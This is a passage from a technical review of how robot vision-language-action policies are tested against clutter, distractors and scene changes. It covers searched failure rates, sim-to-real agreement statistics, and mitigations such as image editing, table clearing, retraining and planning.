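The left side, called the posterior, is the distribution of settings among rollouts with outcome x. Yang and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it from the recorded pairs of settings and outcomes, a method known as neural posterior estimation. Their version handles both continuous settings, such as distances, and discrete ones, such as the table's material. They then draw 5,000 samples from the network for x = success. If the distribution of a setting across these samples has a narrow peak, the policy succeeds only when that setting is near a certain value. If the distribution is flat, the setting matters little.

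In the analysis, successful rollouts mostly had the wrist camera very close to its normal position, while the external camera could move more freely. Success was most likely with the object about half a metre from the robot, probably because that distance is easiest to reach. These settings describe only the cameras and the task objects, so the results don't show which distractor positions make failure likely. The same method could show this if the experimenters varied a distractor's position and estimated the posterior over that position given failure.

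The posterior shows where a policy does relatively well, but its height is not a success rate. Suppose the target is equally often near, at a middle distance and far away, and the policy succeeds 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. Half of the successes then come from near targets, a third from those at a middle distance and a sixth from far ones. A policy with success rates of 9%, 6% and 3% has the same posterior. The success rate at each distance is the posterior multiplied by the overall success rate and divided by the share of rollouts at that distance.

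Sampling from the network can also make the evidence look larger than it is. In the object-placement tests, Yang and colleagues moved the objects within ranges of 10, 20 and 30 cm on two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 95%, 95% and 62.5% of rollouts, and π0 in 22.5%, 20% and 17.5%. These percentages fit 40 rollouts per range, which would give π0 only 24 successes in total. Drawing 5,000 samples from a network trained on so few successes produces a smooth curve but adds no information about the policy.

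### What a searched failure rate measures

Kanwal and colleagues write that the success rate of GR00T N1.6 "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%" under their search. Both tests used the same policy and differed only in how scenes were chosen. Liu and colleagues report a similar spread for a fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO, which failed in 23.5% of unchanged scenes, 56.0% after random rotations of the objects and 83.0% after rotations chosen by their search. A better search might have raised the failure rate to 90% without any change in how the robot would behave in a kitchen.

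Failure rates on scenes found by search can rank policies in the wrong order. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a comparison of three ways to choose LIBERO scenes. The first makes random changes close to the original settings. The second uses CMA-ES, the same optimiser as *Eva-VLA*. It draws batches of scenes from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the scenes with the most failures, so it tends to return many versions of the same few scenes. The third, Q-DEG, adds a reward for variety. It groups scenes by the policy's internal activations at the start of a rollout, and a scene scores well if it causes more failures than earlier scenes in the same group.

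All three methods can change object positions, the camera, the lighting and the colours together, and they run the policy four times in each scene. They keep only scenes with at least one success and one failure, which excludes most impossible scenes. This also excludes about two thirds of solvable scenes with a 90% failure rate, because the policy fails all four runs. The table gives each original policy's success rate, in percent, when Zhao and colleagues reran it on a sample of the kept scenes.

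| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.8 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Random changes | 29.2 | 56.3 | 77.4 |
| CMA-ES | 27.9 | 45.8 | 55.0 |
| Q-DEG | 54.8 | 47.2 | 38.0 |

π0.5 is the best of the three policies on the randomly changed scenes and the worst on the Q-DEG scenes. Each search looks for the weaknesses of one policy, so the columns use different scenes, and π0.5's low score mainly means that Q-DEG searched well against it. For π0-FAST, the scenes from Q-DEG were easier than the random ones. To compare policies on searched scenes, an experimenter would have to run all of them on the same scenes, preferably ones found by searching against each policy in turn.

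Some of the randomly changed scenes in the table also seem to have qualified only because of an unlucky rollout. Every randomly changed scene had at least one failure in its first four rollouts, so π0.5 succeeded in at most 75% of those rollouts. When the team ran the scenes again, π0.5 succeeded in 77.4% of rollouts.

A search can still produce a fair estimate if it records how likely it was to pick each scene. An experimenter can then reweight the failures as with a uniform test, using the search's probabilities in place of the uniform ones, which is called importance sampling. Take the patch that covers 2% of the table, and suppose the distractor is equally likely to stand anywhere in actual use. A search that puts it on the patch in 500 of 1,000 rollouts would see about 450 failures there and 25 elsewhere, a raw failure rate of 47.5%. Failures on the patch get a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04,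 and the others get 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The corrected rate is

(450 × 0.04 + 25 × 1.96)/1,000 = 0.067,

which is the true 6.7%.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* mixes broad sampling into its targeted search, so that every scene has some chance of selection. The published failure rates from *FATE-VLA*, *Eva-VLA* and Q-DEG have no such correction for targeted search. An and colleagues' rollouts cover the table evenly, so their overall rates describe a distractor placed uniformly over it without any correction. This does not hold for the failure rate inside the seven chosen cells, because the search picked those cells for their failures.

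## Repeating the tests on physical robots

Physical tests use far fewer scenes than simulated ones, usually dozens or hundreds, because a person has to put the objects back by hand between rollouts. The scenes are also harder to repeat exactly, since the light or the camera may shift from one rollout to the next. Physical tests are still needed because simulators reproduce some causes of failure poorly, such as slipping grasps, motor delays and camera noise.

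### Putting the objects back

Experimenters usually reproduce a starting layout with an image overlay. They keep a photograph of each layout and, before a rollout, display it half transparent over the live camera picture. Someone then moves the targets and distractors until the two pictures match.

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how long physical tests take. Five people needed 14 seconds on average to restore a scene with five objects. A full test of π0.5, with 10 rollouts on each of 18 tasks, took 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds per rollout, excluding the time three people later spent scoring each video. At that speed, An and colleagues' search for blind spots would take 18 hours of continuous work for one policy and one target position. Their finer map would take more than a week of continuous work.

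The overlay only fixes the objects, so the experimenter also has to control their surroundings. Chen and colleagues hang black curtains around the table, light it with fixed lamps and bolt the arms and the main camera in place. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do something similar with a kit that costs about $1,050 and consists of a photographer's light box, a small SO-101 arm, two cameras and a set of objects. Because people assemble these arms themselves, the same motor command can move two of them to different positions. A calibration step therefore converts each arm's motor readings into joint angles measured from a standard pose. A person who had never seen the benchmark built the kit within an hour.

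Huang and colleagues then ran four policies on a copy of the kit in another place. On five tasks, the average success rate was 49% on the original kit and 48% on the copy. On three tasks with changed objects or colours, it was 55% on the original and 50% on the copy. The first comparison used 100 rollouts per kit, so the difference is uncertain by about 14 points either way. This rules out a large difference between the kits but not a moderate one.

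*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this work by not standardising the scenes. Evaluators at seven universities choose their own objects and tasks. They run two policies in turn from closely matched layouts, without knowing which policy is which, then score each policy's progress and pick the better one. A statistical model combines 612 such comparisons into a ranking. The recordings are a useful source of varied real scenes, but they cannot be used to isolate the effect of clutter because the evaluators do not add distractors while keeping everything else the same.

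### Inside and outside the training distribution

VLA-REPLICA has 90 reference photographs. Fifty show familiar versions of ten tasks, such as putting bread on a plate or folding a towel. Huang and colleagues mapped where objects had stood in the training demonstrations, then picked test positions in the same general area but at varying distances from those spots, so a policy cannot rely on replaying one demonstration. The other 40 photographs show changed versions of eight of the tasks.

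All policies trained on the same 500 demonstrations, 50 per task, and made one attempt at each layout. The published averages cover ten familiar tasks but only eight changed ones, so the middle column below shows the familiar score recalculated for the eight tasks that appear in both. ACT is a smaller network without robot pretraining.

| Policy | Familiar, all ten tasks | Familiar, the eight shared tasks | Changed, the same eight tasks |
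|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 54% | 55% | 35% |
| π0 | 34% | 35% | 30% |
| SmolVLA | 26% | 25% | 30% |
| ACT | 18% | 15% | 7.5% |

The changes are new colours, new shapes, more objects to move, or a different number of repetitions. The scenes can contain distractors, but the test does not vary their number, so the drop does not measure the effect of clutter.

π0.5 went from 22 successes in 40 rollouts to 14, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. Part of the loss comes from tasks that require counting, such as lifting a bowl four times, where successes fell from 5 of 15 to 2 of 15. On the other five tasks they fell from 17 of 25 to 12 of 25. Huang and colleagues describe those results as comparable, but samples this small fit both no loss and a serious one. SmolVLA's apparent improvement is only two extra successes.

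The low scores on familiar objects are the more solid result. π0.5 succeeds nearly every time on LIBERO, but on a real table it fails almost half the time, even after training on the tasks and with the objects unchanged.

### Distractors on a real table

Rasouli and colleagues repeated their clutter experiment with π0 on a UR5e, an industrial arm. They tested four skills (picking, moving, stacking and putting) with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 distractors, and arranged nine scenes for each combination of skill and distractor count, 216 in total. They tested only these six counts because building more scenes would have taken too long. They had fine-tuned π0 on 42 demonstrations per skill, all on tables that held only the task objects.

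π0 succeeded in 47% of the scenes. Success fell as the clutter score rose, and it fell further in the more complex tasks. The robot sometimes went for the wrong object after the team had added just one distractor. This is unsurprising given the fine-tuning, since in the demonstrations π0 never had to ignore an irrelevant object. The trend is clearer than its details. The team divided the scenes into eight levels of clutter, about 27 scenes each, so the success rate at any one level is uncertain by almost 20 points.

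π0 had the same overall success rate in the simulated part of the study, but the match is a coincidence. The two parts used different robots, different training and different numbers of distractors. The robot touched a distractor in 38% of the physical scenes, less than half the simulated rate, probably in part because the real robot had a larger work area and the objects stood further apart.

Physical tests from November 2026 also include distractors. In *Augmentron* (2026), a policy trained only on real demonstrations succeeded at a task with a cup in 86% of 50 rollouts, but in only 16% after the experimenters added distractors. When the experimenters replaced the wooden work surface with reflective steel instead of adding distractors, it still succeeded in 78%, so the policy was much more sensitive to the extra objects than to a large change in the background. These figures come from a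 single trained network, and a second training run might give different ones.

Some distractors hardly test the choice of object. *GenPA* (2026) turns an image generator into a robot policy and has it move a connector from one hub to another, with items such as a game controller and a roll of tape nearby. Neither looks like the connector, and the destination port is always the same. The test can show whether unfamiliar items in the picture disturb the movement, but not whether the policy can pick the right connector out of several.

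### Choosing the better policy

Physical tests are too slow to replace simulation, but they can check it. A simulator may support three separate claims: which of two policies is better, which change to a scene does the most harm, and how often a policy fails in reality. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a simulator that halved every success rate would still rank policies in the correct order, but its failure rates would be too high.

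Guru and colleagues checked their cluttered MolmoSpaces scenes against 295 real rollouts. Some were their own trials of MolmoAct2, and the rest were RoboArena recordings with medium or heavy clutter. The five policies came out in the same order in simulation and reality, with a correlation of r = 0.79. (A value of 1 means that the points lie on a straight rising line, and 0 means no linear relation.)

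That correlation is less certain than 295 rollouts suggest, because each policy contributes only one point to it. With n = 5, the standard test gives

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = 0.79 × √3 / √(1 − 0.79²) ≈ 2.23.

If there were no relation, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about one time in nine (p ≈ 0.11, with three degrees of freedom). An approximate 95% interval for the true correlation runs from −0.30 to 0.99.

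The matching order is stronger evidence, since five policies would fall in the same order by chance only once in 120 times. But it was easy to predict that π0.5 would beat the older π0. The two best policies, DreamZero and MolmoAct2, were less than a point apart in simulation, so another set of scenes could have reversed them. The real rollouts also used different scenes for different policies, which may explain some of the differences between their results on physical robots.

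Testing more policies makes a correlation much more informative. *RoboWorld* (2026) recreated RoboArena tests in a video-generating network, starting from the real opening images, and used GPT-4o to score the results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, gives RoboWorld's correlation with the real ranking as 0.989 across eight policies. The same calculation puts the true value between about 0.94 and 1.00. *RoboWorld* also found that agreement improved with more rollouts, so a weak correlation may only mean that the test had too few of them.

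*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that r becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and that it does not directly measure whether the order is right. Many studies therefore add the mean maximum rank violation. Write Rᵢ for the real success rate of policy i. For N policies,

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ,

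where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A mistake between two nearly equal policies costs little, and a mistake between a good policy and a bad one costs a lot.

In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulation can identify the better of two policies. They built simulated copies of three real scenes and compared two versions of π0.5 on three tasks in each. In eight of the nine comparisons, the version that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot. In the ninth, the policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real rollouts but in 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated ones. The real difference was a single success, with 20 rollouts per policy, so the simulated ranking may still be correct. The MMRV for this pair is only 0.05, although the second policy's simulated success rate is 39 points above its real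 one.

Agreement is weaker in RoboDojo, which tested ten policies both in simulation and on real robots. The rank correlation between their average scores in the two settings, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.58. π0.5 came first of the ten in both. InternVLA-A1 was eighth in simulation and second on real robots, while StarVLA-α went from fourth to eighth. Chen and colleagues did not match the simulated tasks to the physical ones, so the correlation is not a fair test of the simulator's accuracy, but it does show the risk of choosing a policy for one set of tasks from its results on another.

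### Finding the most harmful change

A simulator can show that distractors do more harm than a new camera angle only if the performance drops it produces are roughly the same size as those on a physical robot, or at least in the same order. Few studies test this directly.

Among studies using ordinary physics simulation, *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating its tests on a physical robot. The team copied a real DROID robot and its surroundings in simulation, and adjusted 14 friction and inertia settings until the simulated arm closely followed recorded movements. They ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts, covering three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change. Progress in simulation correlated strongly with progress on the real robot, both overall and within each kind of change (p < 0.001).

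However, a simulator's scores can correlate strongly with real scores even if it ranks the changes in the wrong order. Suppose a policy's real success rates are as follows, and the simulator gets the order of the two changes wrong on both tasks.

| Task and change | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, distractors added | 80% | 70% |
| Easy task, target moved | 70% | 80% |
| Hard task, distractors added | 20% | 10% |
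| Hard task, target moved | 10% | 20% |

The correlation is still 0.95, because scores differ much more between the easy and hard tasks than between the changes. A better check would compare how far each change lowers each policy's score on each task. That takes a lot of data, and the REALM check had only seven or eight pairs of rollouts for each combination of policy, task and change, if every combination was tested.

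In a larger experiment, run only in simulation, Sedlacek and colleagues ranked 15 changes by how far they shifted progress. An unfamiliar target object shifted it most, followed by moving the target and then adding distractors. The ranking counts improvements as well as losses. It is also quite noisy because each score is an average of 25 rollouts. If single rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1, chance alone would produce a typical shift of about 0.11. The purely visual changes, which include distractors, all had shifts of at least 0.12, so those with shifts close to 0.12 may have had little real effect.

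Moving the target also lowered success more than adding distractors did in LIBERO-Plus, so the order is the same in two quite different simulators. The effect of a new camera viewpoint, however, ranks only eighth in REALM, where it sometimes improved progress, while in LIBERO-Plus π0 lost most of its success. The most likely reason is that the policies in REALM were trained on DROID, which contains many viewpoints, and those in LIBERO-Plus on demonstrations with a fixed camera. Even a perfect simulator would therefore give different rankings of these changes for different policies.

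*WorldComposer* (2026) compared four policies at several levels of difficulty in simulated and real scenes. It reports a correlation of r = 0.91 between the two sets of results, with the same trends in both. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a simulator based on the video generator Veo reached r = 0.86 across different kinds of change for one of Google's Gemini Robotics policies. The Veo result is more relevant because it compares changes within a single policy, so easily detected differences between strong and weak policies cannot raise the correlation.

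*CLARO* (2026) is a counterexample for clutter. It tested three systems in which a vision-language model directs the grasping, so they are not robot foundation policies. On a real Franka arm, the best system's success rate fell from 97.5% with at most seven well-spaced objects to 80.0% with eight or more packed closely together. The drop was larger than in simulation, and the two weaker systems also changed places. Simulators may therefore understate the effect of clutter, although the crowded and uncrowded scenes also involved different tasks.

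Chen and colleagues measured very large drops in score under randomised scenes, but only in simulation. They compared 12 tasks in a standard scene and in one where the background, lighting, task objects and clutter all changed, with up to 25 distractors. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

| Policy | Standard scenes | Randomised scenes | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 21.98 | 1.57 | 93% |
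| Spatial Forcing | 21.25 | 6.98 | 67% |
| π0.5 | 20.92 | 5.82 | 72% |
| X-VLA | 17.92 | 3.04 | 83% |
| π0 | 7.18 | 0.71 | 90% |

The top three policies score almost the same in standard scenes, but in randomised ones Spatial Forcing scores more than four times as high as Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA. Because the scene changes were all made at once, the scores do not show how much of the loss comes from the distractors. RoboDojo's physical-robot tests have no matching pair of standard and randomised scenes.

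### Estimating the real failure rate

The evidence is weakest for the actual failure rate, because some simulators underestimate success and others overestimate it. In *DREAM* (2026), tests in a reconstructed scene ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, but success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than on the real robot. The Veo simulator also underestimated success. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reported slightly higher scores in simulation than on the real robot. Without real rollouts, an experimenter cannot tell which way a new simulator errs.

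One known source of error is a rule in the simulator that Nishizawa and colleagues built, which makes an object stick to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it. The rule avoids unrealistic slipping, but it also removes real failures in which an object slides out of a poor grasp. REALM's close agreement is on partial progress, not success. A robot that reaches, grasps and lifts an object but then drops it gets credit for three of the five steps in a "put" task, even though it fails the task.

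A physical failure rate is also an estimate for particular layouts. In RoboDojo's physical test, π0.5 had the highest success rate of any policy, at 12.8%, while people steering the same robots by remote control succeeded every time. The team ran the whole test three times for each of three policies. The standard deviation was at most 1.3 percentage points for the overall success rates, but reached 23 points for single tasks. The overall rates are therefore repeatable on these 180 layouts, but the repeated runs don't show whether they would hold on other layouts.

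A small set of real rollouts can correct a large simulated test. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* develops this idea with layouts that the experimenter runs both on the robot and in simulation. In its simplest form, the corrected success rate is

real rate on the paired layouts + (simulated rate on many layouts − simulated rate on the paired layouts).

Suppose a policy succeeds in 30% of 100 real rollouts. In simulation, it succeeds in 40% of rollouts on the same layouts and 34% of rollouts on 10,000 other layouts. The layouts used in the real tests were therefore six points easier than average in simulation, and subtracting those six points from the real success rate gives a corrected rate of 24%.

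How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the same layout. With the best weighting and unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its value without simulation. 100 real rollouts are then as informative as about 278 without a simulator if ρ is 0.8, but only about 110 if ρ is 0.3. A correlation across policies, such as the 0.79 from MolmoSpaces, cannot be used as ρ, because a simulator can rank policies well and still mispredict which layouts make each of them fail.

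## Ways to make policies fail less in changed scenes

A developer with access to a policy's weights can train it on more varied scenes. Anyone else has to change the camera images the policy receives, the objects on the table, or the system that controls the robot. Researchers have tried all of these, with gains of up to 40 percentage points. The gains are hard to compare because the tests differed in how closely they resembled the new training scenes.

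### Adding clutter to the demonstrations

Guru and colleagues suspect that policies fail in clutter because their training data contains too little of it. In their sample of 396 DROID recordings, 69 (17%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 21%) had four or more objects near the target. An AI model counted the objects using distance in the image, so it could count an object well behind the target as near.

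If the 17% figure holds across all of DROID, the dataset contains about 13,000 crowded scenes. That is still many examples despite the small share, so a lack of them may not be the whole explanation. The study's five policies all had the same fine-tuning data, so their results can't settle the question. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a policy on crowded recordings and another on equally many uncrowded ones.

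Rasouli and colleagues came closer to such a test on their physical robot. For each skill, they added 45 demonstrations with distractors to π0's original 42 clean ones, using nine arrangements at each of five levels of clutter. They fine-tuned π0 on both sets together and repeated the test in the same 216 scenes.

| Share of scenes | Clean demonstrations only | With cluttered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
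| Success | 47% | 65% |
| Success without touching a distractor | 33% | 48% |
| Touched a distractor | 38% | 27% |
| Failed to grasp the target | 29% | 23% |

Success rose by 18 points while grasp failures fell by only 6, which they call an uneven improvement. But grasp failures had less room to fall. Proportionally, all failures fell by 34%, contacts with distractors by 29% and grasp failures by 21%. The fall in grasp failures is also only about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be partly chance.

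The larger problem is that Rasouli and colleagues trained their second policy on more than twice as many demonstrations as their first, and more data can help even without clutter. In *StageCraft*, Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of SmolVLA to pick up a cup in simulation, apparently with no distractors in the demonstrations. With three distractors on the table, the copy trained on 50 demonstrations never succeeded, while the copy trained on 250 succeeded in 85% of rollouts. To show how much of their gain came from the clutter, Rasouli and colleagues would have needed a third policy trained on 87 clean demonstrations per skill.

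Their test scenes were also similar to the new training scenes. The objects were arranged differently, but the robot, laboratory, skills and types of distractor were the same. Rasouli and colleagues doubt that more data alone will solve the problem, because the robot still failed in a third of the scenes under these favourable conditions.

### Replaying old movements in new scenes

Recording demonstrations by hand is slow, so Fei and colleagues generated theirs by changing the LIBERO scenes, replaying the movements from the original demonstrations, and keeping the replays that still completed the task. This gave 2,400 demonstrations with added objects and 4,000 for each of five other changes: background, light, camera, instruction wording and image noise. After filtering, just over 20,000 remained. They used these to fine-tune a version of OpenVLA-OFT for 100,000 steps on eight A100 graphics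 cards.

Success under layout changes rose from 68.7% to 77.6%, or about 136 more successes across the 1,525 scenes. Success under camera changes rose much more, from 55.6% to 92.8%. The same program generated the training and test scenes, and although the team avoided exact repeats, the new training camera angles were only 5° from the test angles.

None of the new demonstrations had a moved target. A replayed movement works only if the target is still where it was, and Fei and colleagues did not consider automatically generated movements reliable enough for other positions. Their data can therefore teach a policy to ignore an extra can, but not to adjust to a mug that has moved. The data might even strengthen a positional shortcut, since every new scene is paired with an old movement. The layout score covers both kinds of change, so a gain with added objects could hide a loss with moved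 targets.

The gain is also modest next to the differences between models. ABot-M0 solved 79.1% of the same layout scenes without any such data.

### Demonstrations from the blind spots

An and colleagues collected new demonstrations with the distractor only in the places where their search had found it does the most harm. They put it at random positions inside the seven worst cells, and a person steered the robot through the task each time. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the policy on the successful attempts.

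Failure rates over the whole table fell by 40% to 85%, depending on the policy and benchmark. On LIBERO, π0's rate fell from 27% to 4% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 33% to 11%. On VLA-Arena, OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 58% to 26%. An and colleagues repeated the process for π0.5 on LIBERO, and its failure rate went from 31% to 16% after one round, 8% after two and 10% after three. They recommend a single round because they consider the later gains limited, but the second round halved the failure rate again.

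These are the largest reductions from retraining, and they come from the test most similar to the new demonstrations. The instruction, the distractor, the target's position and the robot's starting pose were the same as in training. A policy could therefore do well by learning one movement to one place, regardless of what was on the table. Testing with the target moved 10 cm to one side would show whether it had done this.

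An and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned π0.5 on other benchmarks. Its success rate rose from 4% to 14% on VLA-Arena and stayed at zero on VLABench, another set of simulated tasks. The extra training did no visible harm on these benchmarks, but little of the gain carried over to them.

The value of the search itself is also uncertain, because the study includes no policy trained on the same number of demonstrations from random distractor positions. Such a policy might have done nearly as well without the 980 search rollouts. The study also does not report how many demonstrations each policy received, so the amount of human work is unknown.

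### Painting distractors out of the image

A user who can't retrain a policy can still edit the camera images it receives. Earlier filters such as ARRO and PEEK needed either labels chosen by hand or a specially fine-tuned model. *LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model to select what to remove.

1. GPT-4o receives the task and an overhead picture with the objects marked, and lists the relevant ones.
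2. Other programs outline the remaining objects and paint them over with background.
3. The policy receives the edited picture and controls the robot as usual.

The choice takes about two seconds. The team tested LENS with π0.5 on LIBERO's Spatial suite, after adding more bowls like the one the robot had to move. The success rate was 85% without the extra bowls, 50% with them, and 69% with them painted out, so LENS recovered a little over half of the loss. The simulator supplied perfect outlines of every object, so this result doesn't account for detection errors.

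On a real robot, LENS had to find the outlines itself. π0.5 had to put a toy fruit in a bowl, with ten attempts for each of four fruits. It succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts with the original images and 18 of 40 with the edited ones.

Editing the image helps most when it makes the scene look more like the training data. LIBERO's demonstrations show tidy tables, so removing bowls brings the image closer to what π0.5 learned from. The same edit could worsen the results of a policy trained on cluttered tables, because a bare table might look less like its training data.

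*SIR* (2026) trains new policies on a scene graph instead of images. The graph represents the scene as separate objects and the links between them. Adding three to nine distractors hardly affected these policies, while the success of a comparable image-based policy dropped by 3.3% on average.

### When the filter removes the wrong thing

LENS moves the choice of object from π0.5 to GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's mistakes can affect what the robot does. If GPT-4o removes the target, a policy that finds objects by sight cannot locate it, though a policy with a positional shortcut might still reach the right place. If GPT-4o leaves in a lookalike, the policy must still choose between it and the target. In one of the published examples, the instruction was ambiguous and GPT-4o kept two possible destinations.

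Another part of the same study suggests that first choices are often wrong. Liao and colleagues also used LENS with a controller that pushes objects across a table, and let GPT-4o choose again after a failure. The robot succeeded in 80% of these physical trials, but the successes were spread over all the rounds. The version for π0.5 has no second round, so a bad choice lasts for the whole rollout.

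The robot can hit an obstacle that LENS has painted out of the image. When Liao and colleagues combined LENS with a motion planner, the planner still checked for collisions with the objects that LENS had removed. π0.5 has no such check and receives only the edited image. On the real robot, GPT-4o's instructions increase this risk, because they are to treat an object as a distractor when in doubt, unless the task mentions it. "Put the apple in the bowl" doesn't mention a bottle standing between the two, so the bottle could be painted over.

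The practical effect of this is unclear because Liao and colleagues did not report collisions. Hiding obstacles may add few collisions, since policies already hit many visible ones, but it prevents a policy from using any avoidance it has learned.

### Clearing the table first

StageCraft, a system from Pangaonkar and colleagues, removes distractors that the policy can't tolerate. It identifies them from a few earlier rollouts, and a separate program puts them in a bin before the policy starts.

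Write sr(s) for the success rate measured with the set of distractors s on the table. StageCraft keeps the sets with the highest rate,

S = {s : sr(s) = max sr}.

For a new scene with distractors D, StageCraft picks the largest successful set in S that is contained in D, and removes every other distractor. Suppose the policy always succeeded on a clear table and with a roll of tape and a toy together, but sometimes failed with a cloth. If a new table holds the tape, the toy, the cloth and a banana, StageCraft removes the cloth, and also the banana, because no successful set contains one. If the new table holds only the toy, StageCraft removes that too, because the toy never appeared without the tape.

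In StageCraft, a vision-language model carries out this procedure from pictures of the rollouts. Pangaonkar and colleagues tested it on a real robot with SmolVLA and π0.5, which had to stack cups, serve bread on a plate or put a block in a bowl. Given ten example rollouts, StageCraft raised success by 40 points on average in scenes with one to five distractors that were absent from the training data. It added about 200 seconds to each rollout, and a robot could spend most of that time on further attempts. The study does not compare StageCraft with letting the policy try again.

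In simulation, the team also tested the model without the explicit procedure, asking it only to remove as few distractors as possible. In 12 of 25 cases, it removed a cup that the task needed. Following the procedure should prevent this, because the needed objects are present in every successful rollout. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model used in the physical tests, followed the procedure correctly 95% of the time.

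Ten rollouts divided among several sets of distractors leave few attempts per set, however, and one success in one attempt counts as 100%, which ranks above nine successes in ten. In one simulated scene, the weaker SmolVLA succeeded only 21% of the time, but StageCraft left the distractors in place because of a single lucky rollout. With 20 examples per scene instead of one, StageCraft removed an average of 2.2 objects instead of 1.15, but success rose only from 49% to 54%.

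StageCraft can't help when the robot can't lift the objects, or when there are too many to clear one by one. People may also not want a robot to empty the kitchen counter each time it fetches a mug.

### Replacing the policy with a planner

TiPToP, the planning system that Guru and colleagues tested in their cluttered scenes, needs no robot demonstrations. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built it from existing vision models and a motion planner.

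1. A stereo camera on the wrist takes one pair of pictures, from which the system estimates depth and possible grasps.
2. A vision-language model labels the objects and turns the instruction into a goal, such as On(crackers, tray).
3. The system builds a rough 3D shape for each object.
4. The planner tries different sequences of actions and looks for one without collisions. If a can blocks every grasp of the crackers, it plans to move the can first.
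5. The robot carries out the plan without looking again.

TiPToP chooses the object in a separate step and plans how to avoid or move clutter. In eight scenes with distractors, it succeeded in 27 of 45 trials, while a version of π0.5 trained on DROID succeeded in 12. TiPToP's advantage depends heavily on which scenes are counted.

| Scenes with distractors | TiPToP | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
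| Real robot, tests by an outside team | 12 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Real robot, tests by TiPToP's developers | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In the outside team's physical tests, the difference was only three successes. π0.5 did better at moving red cubes to a plate, with five successes to one, because it could try again after a cube slipped. TiPToP can't retry because it never checks whether a grasp worked. On simple tasks without distractors, π0.5 was slightly ahead, with 27 successes in 40 trials to TiPToP's 22.

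The developers also traced the causes of 55 failures in a separate set of 173 trials. Bad grasps caused 31 of them and inaccurate 3D shapes caused 13, while the vision-language model misidentified or misplaced an object in only 6. In MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, by contrast, success fell as clutter increased mainly because the policies chose the wrong object.

TiPToP did nearly twice as well as the best policy in those scenes, but its success also fell as the clutter grew. Two design features probably contribute. It views the table from a single viewpoint, so it has to estimate the hidden side of every object. The default shapes it uses to represent objects are also too large for hollow or curved ones, such as bananas, so narrow gaps appear blocked.

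The system takes less than an hour to set up on a standard DROID robot, and Shen and colleagues adapted it to another arm within a few hours. It can pick up and place objects, and the team added wiping in under a day, but it does not yet open drawers or doors.

### Choosing with and without access to the weights

A user who can't retrain the policy can choose a method based on how the distractors interfere. If they resemble the target but don't block the arm, painting them over takes two seconds and doesn't require moving anything on the table. If they block the arm, they have to be moved, so StageCraft or TiPToP is a better fit. Both of these methods need a calibrated camera, and StageCraft also needs example rollouts for each task. No study has compared the three on the same scenes, so StageCraft's 40-point gain and LENS's 19-point gain in simulation can't be used to judge which works better.

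LENS and StageCraft remove distractors, which helps little if the target has moved. A policy that reaches for the mug's usual place will still do so on a clear table. TiPToP measures where the mug is before every attempt, so it doesn't rely on a usual place.

A user who can retrain should probably begin with a modest number of cluttered demonstrations. Rasouli and colleagues recorded 180, which would take a little over three hours if each lasted 67 seconds, as a physical rollout did in RoboDojo. StageCraft would add that much waiting time in about 60 rollouts, so for a robot in daily use, retraining soon takes less time overall, even counting the computing.

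Those demonstrations should also vary the target's position, which the LIBERO-Plus and blind-spot demonstrations did not. Variety alone may not be enough, since SmolVLA did not learn to find objects from 100,000 demonstrations that placed them all over the table. Training in the setting where the robot will work helps more reliably. On nine MolmoSpaces tasks, MolmoBot policies, which were trained in the same simulator, averaged 60.1%, compared with 46.1% for TiPToP and 13.6% for π0.5.

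That advantage may shrink in a different setting, so some distractors and target positions should be left out of the new demonstrations and reserved for testing. Retraining and planning can also be combined. Shen and colleagues suggest using a learned policy to open a drawer and TiPToP to fill it, but have not yet tested this.
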